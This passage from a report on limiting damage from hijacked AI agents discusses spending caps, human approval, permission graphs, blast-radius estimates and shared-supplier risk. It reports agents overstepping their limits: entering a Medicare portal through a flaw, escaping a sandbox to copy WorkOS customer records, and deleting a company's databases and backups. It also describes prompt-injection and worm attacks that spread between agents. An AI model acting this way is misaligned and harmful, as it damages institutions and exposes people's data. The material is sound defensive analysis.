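A cap on each payment may achieve very little by itself. Suppose the shop's payment system can send refunds to any card, and the shop caps each refund at $100. The average order is $60, so most refunds fit under the cap, and a hijacked agent making one refund a second would refund all 50,000 orders in about 14 hours. With a limit of 30 refunds an hour, the same theft would take 69 days.

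A cap on the daily refund total limits the loss directly, but the shop has to choose the figure. Suppose it refunds $3,000 on a normal day and $9,000 on a busy day in the weeks after Christmas. A cap of $10,000 would never delay an honest customer's refund, but it would let a thief take $7,000 on a normal day. The shop could lose $35,000 if it took five days to notice the theft, and $308,000 if it took 44. A cap of $4,000 would reduce those losses to $5,000 and $44,000, but it would delay many genuine refunds in January.

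A spending cap also has to cover all the agents a thief controls. If a bank lets each customer's agent pay out $200 a day, someone who hijacks 100 agents could steal $20,000 a day without exceeding the limit on any account. A second cap, on the total that all agents can send to one new recipient, would catch the simplest version of this theft, in which all the money goes to the same place. Caps are much less useful for medical records, where deleting a single allergy can harm a patient.

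### Short-lived credentials

A credential that expires after ten minutes, like the one in the hospital example, is useless to a thief who tries to use it later. It offers much less protection against someone who has hijacked the agent, because the agent gets a fresh credential for each task, which the hijacker can also use.

An agent that can open ten records a second could copy 6,000 before a ten-minute credential expired. If the credential opened only one patient's chart, the agent could copy only that chart. Expiry therefore works best when the credential also limits which records the agent can open.

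The institution has to keep the service that issues these credentials running. If the service fails, every agent that depends on it stops working.

### Human approval

A person who must approve an action can stop it before it does harm, but may not look closely. Suppose a clerk reviews 300 payments a day and one in 10,000 is fraudulent. The clerk will see a fraudulent payment about once every 33 working days, after thousands of good ones, and by then has good reason to expect the next payment to be fine.

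The clerk can also judge only what is on the screen. If the agent writes the summary, a hijacker controls what the clerk sees as well as the payment. Agents in Gray Swan's 2026 competition often took a harmful action and then gave the user a normal-looking answer. The payment system itself should therefore show the clerk the recipient and amount.

Asking for approval less often would help the clerk concentrate. A bank could require it only for large payments or new recipients, though an attacker who learned the threshold would stay under it. Shi and colleagues propose a more flexible rule, which takes into account what the agent has been reading. It divides trust by risk:

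safety margin = (trust in the agent's information × trust in its plan) ÷ risk of the action

The agent acts alone above a high threshold, a person decides between the high and low thresholds, and the system refuses below the low one.

For example, a $40 refund might have a risk of 0.3 and the agent's plan a trust of 0.9, with the thresholds set at 2 and 1. If the agent has read only the shop's own order database, its information might score 0.9, so the margin is 2.7 and the refund goes through. After the agent reads a customer's email, the information score might fall to 0.6, which lowers the margin to 1.8 and sends the refund to a clerk. After it opens an unfamiliar web page, the score might fall to 0.3, which lowers the margin to 0.9, and the system refuses the refund.

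The rule is broadly sensible, because an agent that has just read a stranger's text is more likely to have been hijacked. But someone has to choose the rule's numbers, and trust has no standard unit of measurement. A customer service agent reads strangers' messages all day, so the rule could send nearly all of its actions to a clerk for review, and the clerk would soon stop reading them.

### Checks outside the model

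Limits on an agent are much stronger when the model can't overrule them. Aviv Nahum, who runs the company Above Security, makes this point in an interview for *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). He argues that nobody should rely on a system to contain itself, and wants independent enforcement and strong isolation.

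Checks in ordinary software also withstand repeated attempts better than a model does. An attack that fails against a model 99 times may work on the hundredth, whereas a payment system that correctly refuses one $5,000 refund will refuse the next thousand identical requests. The shop can test this every night by sending the payment system such a request, without first hijacking its own agent.

Such a check needs a fixed fact that separates a right action from a wrong one, such as the price of the order or the email address on file. Many decisions have no such fact. Suppose a planted sentence in a reference letter leads a bank's agent to recommend a loan for someone who can't repay it. The amount is within the bank's limits, the form is complete, and the recommendation looks like any other. Software can check that the income on the form matches the payslips, but it can't easily check the agent's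 judgement.

Checks can also disappear when developers rewrite the software, as Bankr's protection against Grok's replies did.

### Narrow permissions that combine

Two permissions that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. Suppose a bank's agent is allowed to update a customer's postal address and order a replacement card, both of which staff do every day. A hijacker can change the address to one they choose, then have the customer's new card sent there.

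Reviewing permissions one at a time won't reveal which ones are dangerous together, such as permission to change an address and permission to issue a card. An agent with 20 permissions has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, and few institutions will check them all. Splitting the two permissions between two agents may not help either, if a hijacker can get one agent to change the address and then get the card through a routine request to the other.

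Checking each action as it happens has the same weakness because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a step can look harmless on its own and still prepare for a harmful one. A bank can still forbid the combinations it knows about, for example by refusing to post a card to any address that changed in the past 30 days. That rule would inconvenience people who have just moved house, who are the most likely to need both an address change and a new card.

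### Flaws that extend an agent's reach

The most serious objection to relying on permissions is that a capable agent may find a software flaw that lets it reach more than its owner intended. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether models can find such flaws without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run. However, AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start.

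AISI had not planted a way in, so the owner of a real network like this one could have carefully listed its permissions and still missed the routes the models used. An estimate based on such a list gives only the minimum a hijacked agent can reach.

An agent's permissions can greatly understate the expected damage from a hijacking. Suppose a scheduling agent may read 200 appointments at a hospital that holds a million patient records. If the hijacker can reach only what the agent is permitted to read, 200 people are exposed. If the hijacker also has a 1% chance of reaching all the other records, the expected number of people exposed rises to about 10,200, nearly all of them people whose records the agent had no permission to open.

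AISI has also found that an owner can be wrong about how its own system is set up, even before anyone attacks it. Over two weeks, AISI staff used a range of models to search a staging copy of the institute's research platform for setup mistakes. One mistake they found would have let an attacker impersonate other users, and AISI fixed it. Other institutions could search their own systems in the same way, preferably before connecting an agent to them.

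How far the objection applies depends on the agent's tools. An agent with a command line or unrestricted web access can run its own code or explore the network, but one that can only find, book and cancel appointments cannot, even if its underlying model is excellent at hacking. For a hospital, removing a command line that the scheduling agent never needed may reduce the risk more than cutting its appointments from 200 to 100.

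Models also still fail against many targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in tests on real software and hardware, the model had a 39% success rate on hard challenges, compared with 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite.

An active defence might also have changed AISI's result. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, by the security company Alias Robotics, describes an experiment in which an automated defender closed off connections and changed the network's rules during the attack. It reports that the attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the setup. The company is promoting its own technology. The wide range also suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the network.

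### Two agents that no outsider hijacked

In two incidents in 2026, agents got into systems their operators had not meant them to enter. No outsider had hijacked either agent, but the incidents are still relevant to hijacking because permissions that fail to stop an agent acting on its own would also fail to stop one that an attacker controls.

The first was at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says its models accessed government websites without authorisation "during internal training and evaluation". One of its agents was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then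 got into a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June (19 June in Australia).

The agent needed no private account or password, because it had found a flaw in the portal's public interface. It read some internal files and settings and wrote a small test file. OpenAI told the Australian government that its own review had found "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". Robinson (2026), in *OpenAI's Medicare Incident Raises Health Security Questions*, reported in late September that Australia's signals intelligence agency was supporting an ongoing investigation.

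The second incident happened at WorkOS, which sells login and identity software to other companies. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), an AI agent that a security researcher was testing escaped its isolated environment and got into one of the company's internal sales tools. The agent took customers' contact details, account histories and excerpts from sales calls and support discussions. WorkOS says the incident affected only its sales and support data. The researcher said they had deleted all the data and had not shared any of it.

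An independent forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence with WorkOS's logs, so WorkOS has probably identified the right person. The logs are weaker evidence that the agent escaped by accident. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) notes that the accident claim comes from the researcher, and that nobody has publicly explained how the agent got out.

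WorkOS blames four gaps in its own protection. Anyone on the internet could reach the tool, and it accepted a predictable credential meant only for developers' own machines. Nothing limited how fast the agent could request records, and the company's monitoring did not catch the activity in time. WorkOS had moved most of its internal tools to a platform with stronger protection, but not this one. A company's usual standard is therefore a poor guide to what an agent can reach, since the agent may find the one system that falls short of it.

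### How long misuse goes unnoticed

The table compares how long it took to discover the two incidents and the Instagram takeovers.

| Incident | Access began | Discovered | Interval | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Up to 55 days | OpenAI reviewed old test and training runs |
| WorkOS | 25 October | 30 October | 5 days | An employee noticed heavy use of a connected system |
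| Instagram | 17 April | 31 May | 44 days | Meta found it as instructions spread on Telegram |

A longer delay in catching an attack did not always mean more damage. The Instagram thieves kept taking accounts throughout the 44 days, so stopping them any day sooner would have spared more users. The agent at WorkOS got in on 25 October but did not take records in bulk until 30 October, and WorkOS noticed only after the copying had finished. An alarm could have prevented most of the loss on the first day, but almost none of it an hour after the bulk copying.

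The agent in the Australian case apparently got into the portal only once, for about an hour, so discovering this faster would probably not have changed what it read. But the government could have fixed the flaw sooner, before someone malicious found it.

Discovering an incident also does little to help the victim until someone tells them about it. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare incident internally by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September, 83 days after the access. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI had wanted to investigate first and give the government a full account, but now accepts that it should have shared its early findings. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. According to Information Age, staff found it in a daily check almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

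OpenAI had kept enough information to reconstruct what its agent did, but that information was among billions of runs that nobody had reviewed. Logs help an institution repair damage afterwards, but they can limit damage in progress only if a person or an automated system reads them in time.

Reviewing logs once a day may be too slow to stop an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest successful run in AISI's test took 5 hours 18 minutes, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A company that reads its logs every morning might not learn of a similar attack until it is over.

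Automatic alarms react faster, but they also go off when nothing is wrong. If a bank's agents take 100,000 actions a day and the alarm wrongly flags 0.1% of them, staff get 100 false alerts a day. At ten minutes each, checking them takes nearly 17 hours. The bank could instead have the alarm suspend an agent until someone has checked the alert, but this would interrupt legitimate work 100 times a day. A less sensitive alarm would cause fewer interruptions but miss more harmful actions.

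OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned and gives agents saved copies of web pages instead. It has also changed its monitoring, which it says would now detect activity like the Australian case and alert staff for urgent review. The block is more reassuring because it works even if nobody responds to the alert.

### What the limits achieve and what they cost

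The best evidence is for limits that remove an ability entirely or check a fixed fact. On Instagram, two-factor authentication seems to have kept attackers out of most of the accounts that had it. In the study of data analysis agents, none of the attacks on the agent inside a container reached the host computer. The theft from Grok's wallet happened after Bankr's developers had dropped their protection against Grok's replies, so it allows a rough comparison of the same service with and without a check.

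The case for rate limits, expiring credentials and human approval rests more on reasoning than on trials. WorkOS believes that the controls it lacked would have reduced the damage or prevented the incident, but its opinion is weaker evidence than an attack that a control stopped. Such attacks rarely become public. When a payment system blocks a fraudulent refund, usually the only record is a line in a log, so published incidents probably make limits look less effective than they are.

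Some of these limits have almost no drawbacks. WorkOS says outsiders should never have been able to reach its sales tool, so cutting the tool off from the public internet presumably took away nothing its staff needed. The online shop would presumably also lose little by stopping its agent from sending refunds to new cards.

A limit has greater drawbacks when it restricts the work the agent is meant to do. OpenAI's research agents can no longer look up changes made to a page after it was saved. A bank customer whose agent has read-only access still has to move her savings herself.

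Careful human approval can use up most of the time an agent saves. Suppose an agent saves the clerk two minutes on each of those 300 daily payments, or ten hours a day. If the clerk approves each one in 20 seconds, which is long enough to check very little, the bank keeps more than eight of those hours. If the clerk takes 90 seconds to compare each payment with the original invoice, the bank keeps only two and a half.

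An institution can reserve slow checks for actions that are hard to reverse. A hospital might let its agent reschedule routine appointments without review, because a phone call can usually fix a mistake, but have a pharmacist compare every changed dose with the original prescription.

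## How one compromise reaches many institutions

A bank can cap its agent's payments and have a clerk check them, but other companies may also hold credentials for the bank's systems. An attacker can reach many institutions through a supplier that stores their tokens, through a weakness in a model they all use, or through content their agents pass to one another. Criminals have already stolen from hundreds of companies through a single supplier, but the evidence that attacks spread from agent to agent comes from laboratories.

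### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat agent, sold by the software company Salesloft, that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of these businesses kept their customer records in Salesforce and connected Drift to it by giving Drift a token for their Salesforce account. Drift's systems therefore held tokens for many companies.

An attacker had access to Salesloft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub from March to June 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* reports that the attacker then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. Salesloft did not explain how the attacker got into either one.

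With a stolen token, the attacker could query a client's Salesforce records directly, without going through the chat agent. Even a model that nobody could hijack would therefore not have prevented the attack.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the campaign, dates the thefts to between 8 and 18 August. The attacker queried clients' Salesforce accounts for users, customer accounts, sales opportunities and support cases, and exported large volumes of data. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other systems, which Google thinks was the main purpose. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Google later found that the attacker had also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

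The usual figure of 700 victims comes from Google's Austin Larsen, who said the company knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations", according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. Later accounts often drop "potentially". Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers", and The Hacker News counted 22 companies that had publicly confirmed an impact by September. These figures are compatible, because Salesforce has many customers and most victims have little reason to publicise a theft. There is good evidence that the attack affected hundreds of organizations, but the figure of 700 is less certain.

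Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a detailed account of its own loss. The attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August, spent several days learning how it was organised, and on 17 August copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare heard about the theft on 23 August, three days after Salesloft revoked the tokens.

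The stolen text contained 104 tokens for Cloudflare's own services. Customers sometimes paste tokens into support requests. Cloudflare replaced all 104 and found no suspicious activity involving them, but the theft could have spread from Salesloft to its client Cloudflare and then to Cloudflare's customers.

Cloudflare used Drift to let visitors to its website contact it. That hardly seems to require permission to export every support case, so a token with fewer permissions might have made the theft much smaller.

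### Why the attack failed at Okta

The identity company Okta also used Drift, and the attacker tried a stolen token on its Salesforce account. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* reports that the attempt failed because Okta had restricted the network addresses from which the token would work. Okta sells identity security and benefits from telling this story, but it did match the attempts in its logs against details Google had published. The case is a rare public example of a control that stopped a real attack.

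CyberScoop reports that many companies don't restrict tokens to approved addresses because the work is manual and every supplier has to cooperate. The restriction also doesn't stop an attacker who sends requests from the supplier's own servers, because those addresses are approved.

Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) describes a second theft of the same type that autumn. Attackers took tokens from Gainsight, whose software also connects to Salesforce, and Okta says more than 200 organisations were exposed. A bank that bans AI agents could therefore still be exposed to this kind of theft through its other suppliers.

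One advantage of central storage is that a supplier can cut off an attacker everywhere at once. Google said the Drift thefts stopped when Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens.

### The same model in many institutions

A weakness in a shared model is less useful to an attacker than a store of stolen tokens, because the attacker still has to reach and hijack each bank's agent separately.

An attacker can reuse an instruction that works. In Gray Swan's 2026 competition, successful attacks worked again about half the time. At that rate, one email sent to 100 banks with identical agents might hijack about 50 of them. Real banks would do better, since their agents differ. Choosing different models would help only partly, because attacks that worked on the strongest model often worked on the others too.

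A shared model can also be quicker to repair, because the supplier can protect every customer at once, as Microsoft did when it fixed EchoLeak. If 100 hospitals each ran their own copy of an open-weight model, each would have to install the fix, and some would be slow to do so.

### Agents that pass content to one another

One agent's output often becomes another's input, so a planted instruction can pass from one agent to the next. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, measured how far such instructions spread after a single message, with nobody taking any further action. They reached all three agents in a chain on each of three open-source agent frameworks, and also in a chain that crossed frameworks. In another test, an agent with few permissions passed the attacker's instructions to one with more, which carried them out.

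Zha and Wang infer from the agents' schedules that the content could reach every connected agent "within minutes". Agents on these frameworks wake at intervals to check for work, and they can pass the content on each time they wake. Spreading through a chain of three agents takes up to about 15 minutes if they wake every five minutes, or up to three days if they wake once a day, which gives somebody more time to notice.

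Zha and Wang tested the effect of permissions on only one framework. There, an agent that could not send messages stayed compromised but did not spread the content, while one that could not write files spread the content but did not retain it. Removing both permissions stopped both effects but also kept the agent from doing its normal work.

Zha and Wang therefore built a defence with four parts. The software stops a file that may contain an attacker's text from reaching the model while the agent still has risky permissions. It prevents the agent from rewriting its own core settings, and it admits only entries in a fixed format to the agent's trusted memory. When an agent has to read outside material, such as emails, it may still summarise it, but afterwards it needs approval to message other agents. These measures blocked every attack the pair had demonstrated, and normal work continued.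 Zha and Wang also prove that no attack of this kind can complete its cycle, provided the software tracks untrusted content and checks every relevant read and every risky action. An institution would have to make sure that no tool bypassed those checks.

Both models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the planted content every time. Both are old, and newer models would probably slow the spread considerably. Suppose each hijacked agent contacts n others, and each of those has a probability p of being hijacked. The attack keeps growing only if n × p is greater than 1. At the 8.5% success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gray Swan's competition, each hijacked agent would have to contact at least 12 others. At the 0.21% OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra, the minimum would be 477. Repeated messages would raise p, so an agent that contacts the same agents every hour would need fewer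 contacts to keep the attack growing.

The content also needs a way to move between institutions. Zha and Wang's agents shared messaging channels, which agents at rival banks seldom do. Banks mostly exchange payment messages, whose fields for amounts and account numbers leave little room for an instruction. Hospitals send each other referral letters in ordinary prose, and an agent preparing for an appointment has to read them. Hospitals may therefore be more exposed to this kind of spread than banks.

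### Ten coding agents and one compromised service

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, measured how many agents an attacker could hijack through one shared service. Ten coding agents, each working for a different developer, called the compromised service during their normal tasks. The researchers counted the agents that then did something harmful, such as sending out a (fake) secret key. They repeated the test 15 times for each model.

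| Model | Average share of the ten agents compromised |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% |
| Codestral-2508 | 98.7% |

Fu and colleagues call this share the blast radius. It counts agents and does not measure how much each victim would lose. The service used a different attack for each of the ten agents, and no human approved the agents' actions.

For GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the shares equal the ten attacks' success rates in separate tests on single agents. Sharing a service therefore gave one attacker access to all ten agents without making any one of them easier to hijack.

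Agents seem much more likely to act on text returned by a service they have called than on text in a document they have found. With GPT-5.4-mini, the same attack text succeeded 8.9% of the time in a document and 93.3% of the time when the service returned it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 2.2% and 97.8%. A shared service is therefore an especially good place to attack from.

Finished products resisted better than the researchers' basic agent. The ten attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time against OpenAI's Codex and 58.7% against Anthropic's Claude Code, so a compromised service might have hijacked about six agents in ten. Some of that resistance depended on the attacks' wording. Three attacks that had almost always failed succeeded in between a third and three quarters of trials after the researchers rephrased them.

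Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 still succeeded 94.7% of the time when the agent's instructions included a general warning. A strict list of forbidden actions cut this to 6.0%, but the agent then completed only 60.7% of comparable legitimate requests.

The study also tested spread between agents, and planted content passed through five agents in a row with each of the three models. This shows that such a chain is possible but not how often one would succeed.

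### How closely the laboratory resembles a bank or hospital

A bank's own coding agents, like those that find and repair weaknesses in BNY's software, are the closest match to the agents Fu and colleagues tested, because they also have to run programs, read error messages and act on them. Even for coding agents, the researchers do not claim that their success rates would hold in real systems. They used a small to-do list application, and a bank's access controls might have blocked some of the actions.

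An agent that books hospital appointments has much less in common with the agents in the test. Several of the ten attacks made the agent install software, delete files or change who could open them, which an agent without a command line can't do. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to how many scheduling agents an attacker could hijack, or what those agents would then do.

Scheduling and lending agents depend on replies from outside services. A lender's agent might ask a credit bureau for a report, and a hospital's agent might ask an insurer whether it covers a treatment. If many institutions use the same bureau or insurer, an attacker who controls its replies can reach all their agents. An institution can reduce this danger by accepting only fixed fields, such as a credit score between 300 and 850, and keeping free text away from the agent.

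### The average year and the worst year

A shared weakness can make a disaster far more likely without changing the average number of victims. In the earlier example, 100 banks each have a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, so the average is one bank a year whether the causes are separate or shared.

If 100 banks each have a 1% chance of being hit in a given year and the causes are separate, the number hit follows the binomial distribution. The chance that exactly k banks are hit is C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100 − k), where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k banks from 100. The chance that ten or more are hit is about one in 13 million. If one shared fault causes every compromise, then on average no bank is hit in 99 years out of 100, and all 100 are hit together in the remaining year.

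Real banks are somewhere in between. The middle row of the table assumes that a tenth of each bank's risk comes from a shared supplier.

| Where each bank's 1% risk comes from | Average banks hit per year | Chance of a year with none | Chance of ten or more in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate causes only | 1 | 37% | 1 in 13 million |
| 0.9% separate, 0.1% shared | 1 | 40% | 1 in 1,000 |
| One shared cause only | 1 | 99% | 1 in 100 |

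Even that small shared part makes a year with ten or more victims about 13,000 times as likely. It barely affects ordinary years, so a regulator who looked only at incident counts from the past few years would probably not notice it.

A bank's own controls still help. Suppose the shared fault is the only risk, but each bank has an even chance of blocking the attack, as Okta did. The average falls to one failure every two years, and the bad year brings about 50 failures instead of 100. However, the bad year still comes once a century, because the banks' controls don't make the supplier safer. For this reason, some people think limits at each institution are not enough.

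Each bank may still have good reason to choose the shared supplier. If the supplier's better security cuts each bank's annual risk from 1% to 0.5%, every bank is safer than it would be alone. But all 100 banks would then fail together once every 200 years on average, which would almost never happen with separate suppliers.

### What the financial stability bodies say

On 10 June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published a consultation report proposing 12 non-binding "sound practices" for financial institutions adopting AI (FSB, 2026). PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that the risks from agents "can materialise at great speed" and that humans may find an agent's actions "difficult or impossible" to undo.

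For agents that move money, the FSB recommends restricted access to payment systems, a record of every transaction, and human approval above a set amount, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. These limits apply within one institution. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* summarises the practice most relevant to shared suppliers: firms should manage supply chain and concentration risks and plan for keeping the business running.

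The FSB also suggests treating agents as "synthetic employees", with controls adapted from those for staff. The comparison helps in deciding who supervises an agent and when to withdraw its access, but it understates the risk that many agents fail at once. A letter that fools one clerk will not usually fool every clerk at every bank, whereas an attack that works on one agent may work on all agents running on the same model.

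The FSB's report mentions that several agents "may interact in unanticipated ways". Ramasamy argues in *Response to Consultation* that this deserves more detail, particularly about the points where one agent hands work to another. The FSB discusses agents within one institution, so it does not address what happens when agents from different banks deal with each other.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, is more concerned about attackers who use advanced models. Its warning, *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), adopted in June and published in July, lists dependence on a few AI providers as one of four areas of weakness. Those providers depend on cloud companies and widely used software. The ESRB expects incidents to spread quickly if they affect a critical supplier, and says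 no fully effective framework exists for reducing the risk. It raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June.

Customers of a shared provider can also lose service without an attack. ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) notes that Anthropic suspended all customers' access to some of its models, citing US export controls. Any bank that had built an agent on one of those models would have needed a replacement immediately.

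The Bank of England made a similar argument about attackers in its July financial stability report. The Bank expects frontier AI to help defenders but also to make cyber-attacks more sophisticated and damaging, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). Like most of the ESRB's warning, this argument concerns the attacker's own AI, so it would apply even to a bank that ran no agents.

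The ESRB acknowledges that information on the real-world use of frontier models is limited, although it finds the available evidence consistent. It describes three hypothetical crises, from a local incident to disruption of the whole system, but does not assign a probability to any of them.

To estimate how much of the risk is shared, a regulator would need to know which institutions' agents rely on which models, suppliers and credential stores. The ESRB says even a single institution struggles to establish where it uses AI, because the systems include internal agents and connections to other companies. A regulator that combined incomplete lists from each institution could easily miss a supplier that many of them share.

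## How the size of the damage is estimated

Even without a full list of shared suppliers, a bank or hospital can estimate how much it could lose if one of its own agents were hijacked. It can count everything the agent can reach, work out how much of that a hijacker could take or change before somebody stops the agent, and then estimate the cost of the damage. Each step makes the estimate more useful but requires information that is harder to get.

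### Counting what the agent can reach

An institution can find an agent's reach by drawing a graph. Each point is an identity, such as an agent or an employee, or a resource, such as a database or a mailbox. An arrow shows that one point gives access to another. The institution then follows the arrows out from the agent until it finds no new points. Shi and colleagues report that graph-based studies define the scope of an attack's impact as the set of all resources an identity can access.

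Suppose a hospital's billing agent has read-only access to the billing database and a shared mailbox. The mailbox receives password reset links for an insurer's claims portal, and anyone logged in to the portal can change the bank account the insurer pays into. The graph therefore contains a path from the agent to the hospital's income, even though the agent has only these two permissions.

Finding all the arrows is the hard part. A healthcare governance specialist quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) describes one that is easy to miss. An employee who is allowed to see patients' health information creates an agent that works with the employee's access, then shares the agent with a colleague who has no such clearance. The colleague can now get the information by asking the agent. Nobody changed the colleague's permissions, so a graph drawn from the staff directory would show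 no connection between the colleague and the records. Undiscovered software flaws are missing too, so the count is a minimum.

A plain count also treats a lunch menu and a customer database as one resource each. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives each resource a score between 0 and 1 instead:

score = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

Scope reflects how many people or systems the resource affects, irreversibility how hard the damage is to undo in the time available, and sensitivity how confidential the data is. Muruaga gives these illustrative scores:

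| Resource | Scope | Irreversibility | Sensitivity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user's calendar entry | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| A shared team document | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| A customer's personal record | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| Sending an email outside the company | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| A production database | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 |

The ranking depends on the weights, which are a matter of judgement. Here, sending an email scores higher than a customer's record, but if a hospital gave sensitivity a weight of 0.6 and the other two factors 0.2 each, the record would score 0.86 and the email 0.64. The scores can help a security team decide which permissions to examine first, but nobody can convert them into a loss.

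Muruaga also uses the scores as a budget for each session. Software outside the model adds up the scores of the resources the agent has used and refuses any action that would push the total over the limit. The agent's maximal blast radius at any moment is the set of permitted resources whose scores fit within the remaining budget. With 0.5 left, an agent could open the calendar entry or the team document, but not both, and it could not open the customer's record.

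When one agent delegates work to another, what the first has already spent still counts against the budget, and the second can't receive wider permissions than the first has. Muruaga proves that the maximal blast radius therefore never grows along a chain of agents. The proof assumes that nobody has compromised the software that enforces the budget. It also covers only a single session, and an attack split between two sessions got past the system in one of Muruaga's tests.

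### How much happens before someone stops it

A hijacker needs time to use an agent's reach. If the agent can reach R records, misuses them at a rate r and keeps going for a time T, then:

records harmed ≤ the smaller of R and r × T

The same limit applies whether damage is counted in accounts, payments or dollars. The time T runs until somebody stops the agent, which may be well after the first alarm.

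The formula shows which control would help. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS Software deleted the company's production databases and their backups in nine seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). The most recent surviving copy was three months old. Nobody had hijacked the agent, but its token had too many permissions. No security team could have reacted in nine seconds, so PocketOS could have reduced the loss only by limiting what the agent could reach. Faster detection helps more when an agent can only work slowly.

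The rate is rarely steady. The agent that got into WorkOS's sales tool was inside for days before it copied records in bulk, so the company could have learned little from an average rate about how much time it had. The formula also treats all records as equally valuable and leaves out damage done after T through accounts the agent created.

### A billing agent

The figures in this example are invented. A hospital's billing agent can reach 400,000 patient records. Once hijacked, it reads 50 records a minute, and the hospital stops it after six hours. By then it has read 50 × 360 = 18,000 of the 400,000 records. If each stolen record costs the hospital $200, the incident costs $3.6 million.

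If the agent has a 2% chance of being hijacked each year, the hospital's expected annual loss is 2% of $3.6 million, or $72,000. *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (2025) calls this figure annual loss expectancy.

If the hospital limits the agent to 20 reads an hour, which is enough for its normal work, a hijacker gets 120 records in six hours. The loss falls to $24,000 and the expected annual loss to $480. Each row of the table changes one assumption, except the last, which combines the hourly limit with slow detection.

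| Change | Records taken | Loss per incident | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18,000 | $3.6 million | $72,000 |
| Agent can reach only 40,000 records | 18,000 | $3.6 million | $72,000 |
| Each record costs $20 | 18,000 | $360,000 | $7,200 |
| Yearly chance of a hijacking is 20% | 18,000 | $3.6 million | $720,000 |
| Hospital takes 44 days to stop it | 400,000 | $80 million | $1.6 million |
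| Cap of 20 reads an hour | 120 | $24,000 | $480 |
| Cap of 20 reads an hour, 44 days | 21,120 | $4.2 million | $84,480 |

The time taken to stop the agent has the largest effect on the uncapped loss. Meta took 44 days to discover the Instagram takeovers, and longer delays are common. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach. At 50 records a minute, the agent would read all 400,000 in five and a half days. Stopping it after that would not reduce the loss, and only a smaller reach would have helped. Cutting the reach to 40,000 records makes no difference if the hospital stops the agent in six hours, but saves $72 million if the hospital takes 44 days.

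The last row shows a drawback of the cap, which is that an agent reading 20 records an hour looks as though it is doing its job and is harder to notice than one that suddenly reads 50 a minute. If the cap delays discovery from six hours to more than 37.5 days, the thief gets more records than without the cap. The hospital therefore needs another sign of misuse, such as the agent opening records when it has no claim to prepare.

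### The average year and the bad year

The $72,000 is a yearly average. This hospital loses nothing in 98 years out of 100 and $3.6 million in each of the other two. If it put $72,000 aside every year, it would take 50 years to save enough for one incident.

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a widely used method for estimating such losses in money. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) notes that several older guides to cyber risk explain how to organise an assessment but do not prescribe one way to estimate how often losses happen or how large they are. FAIR requires an analyst to define a particular scenario, then estimate its frequency and cost separately.

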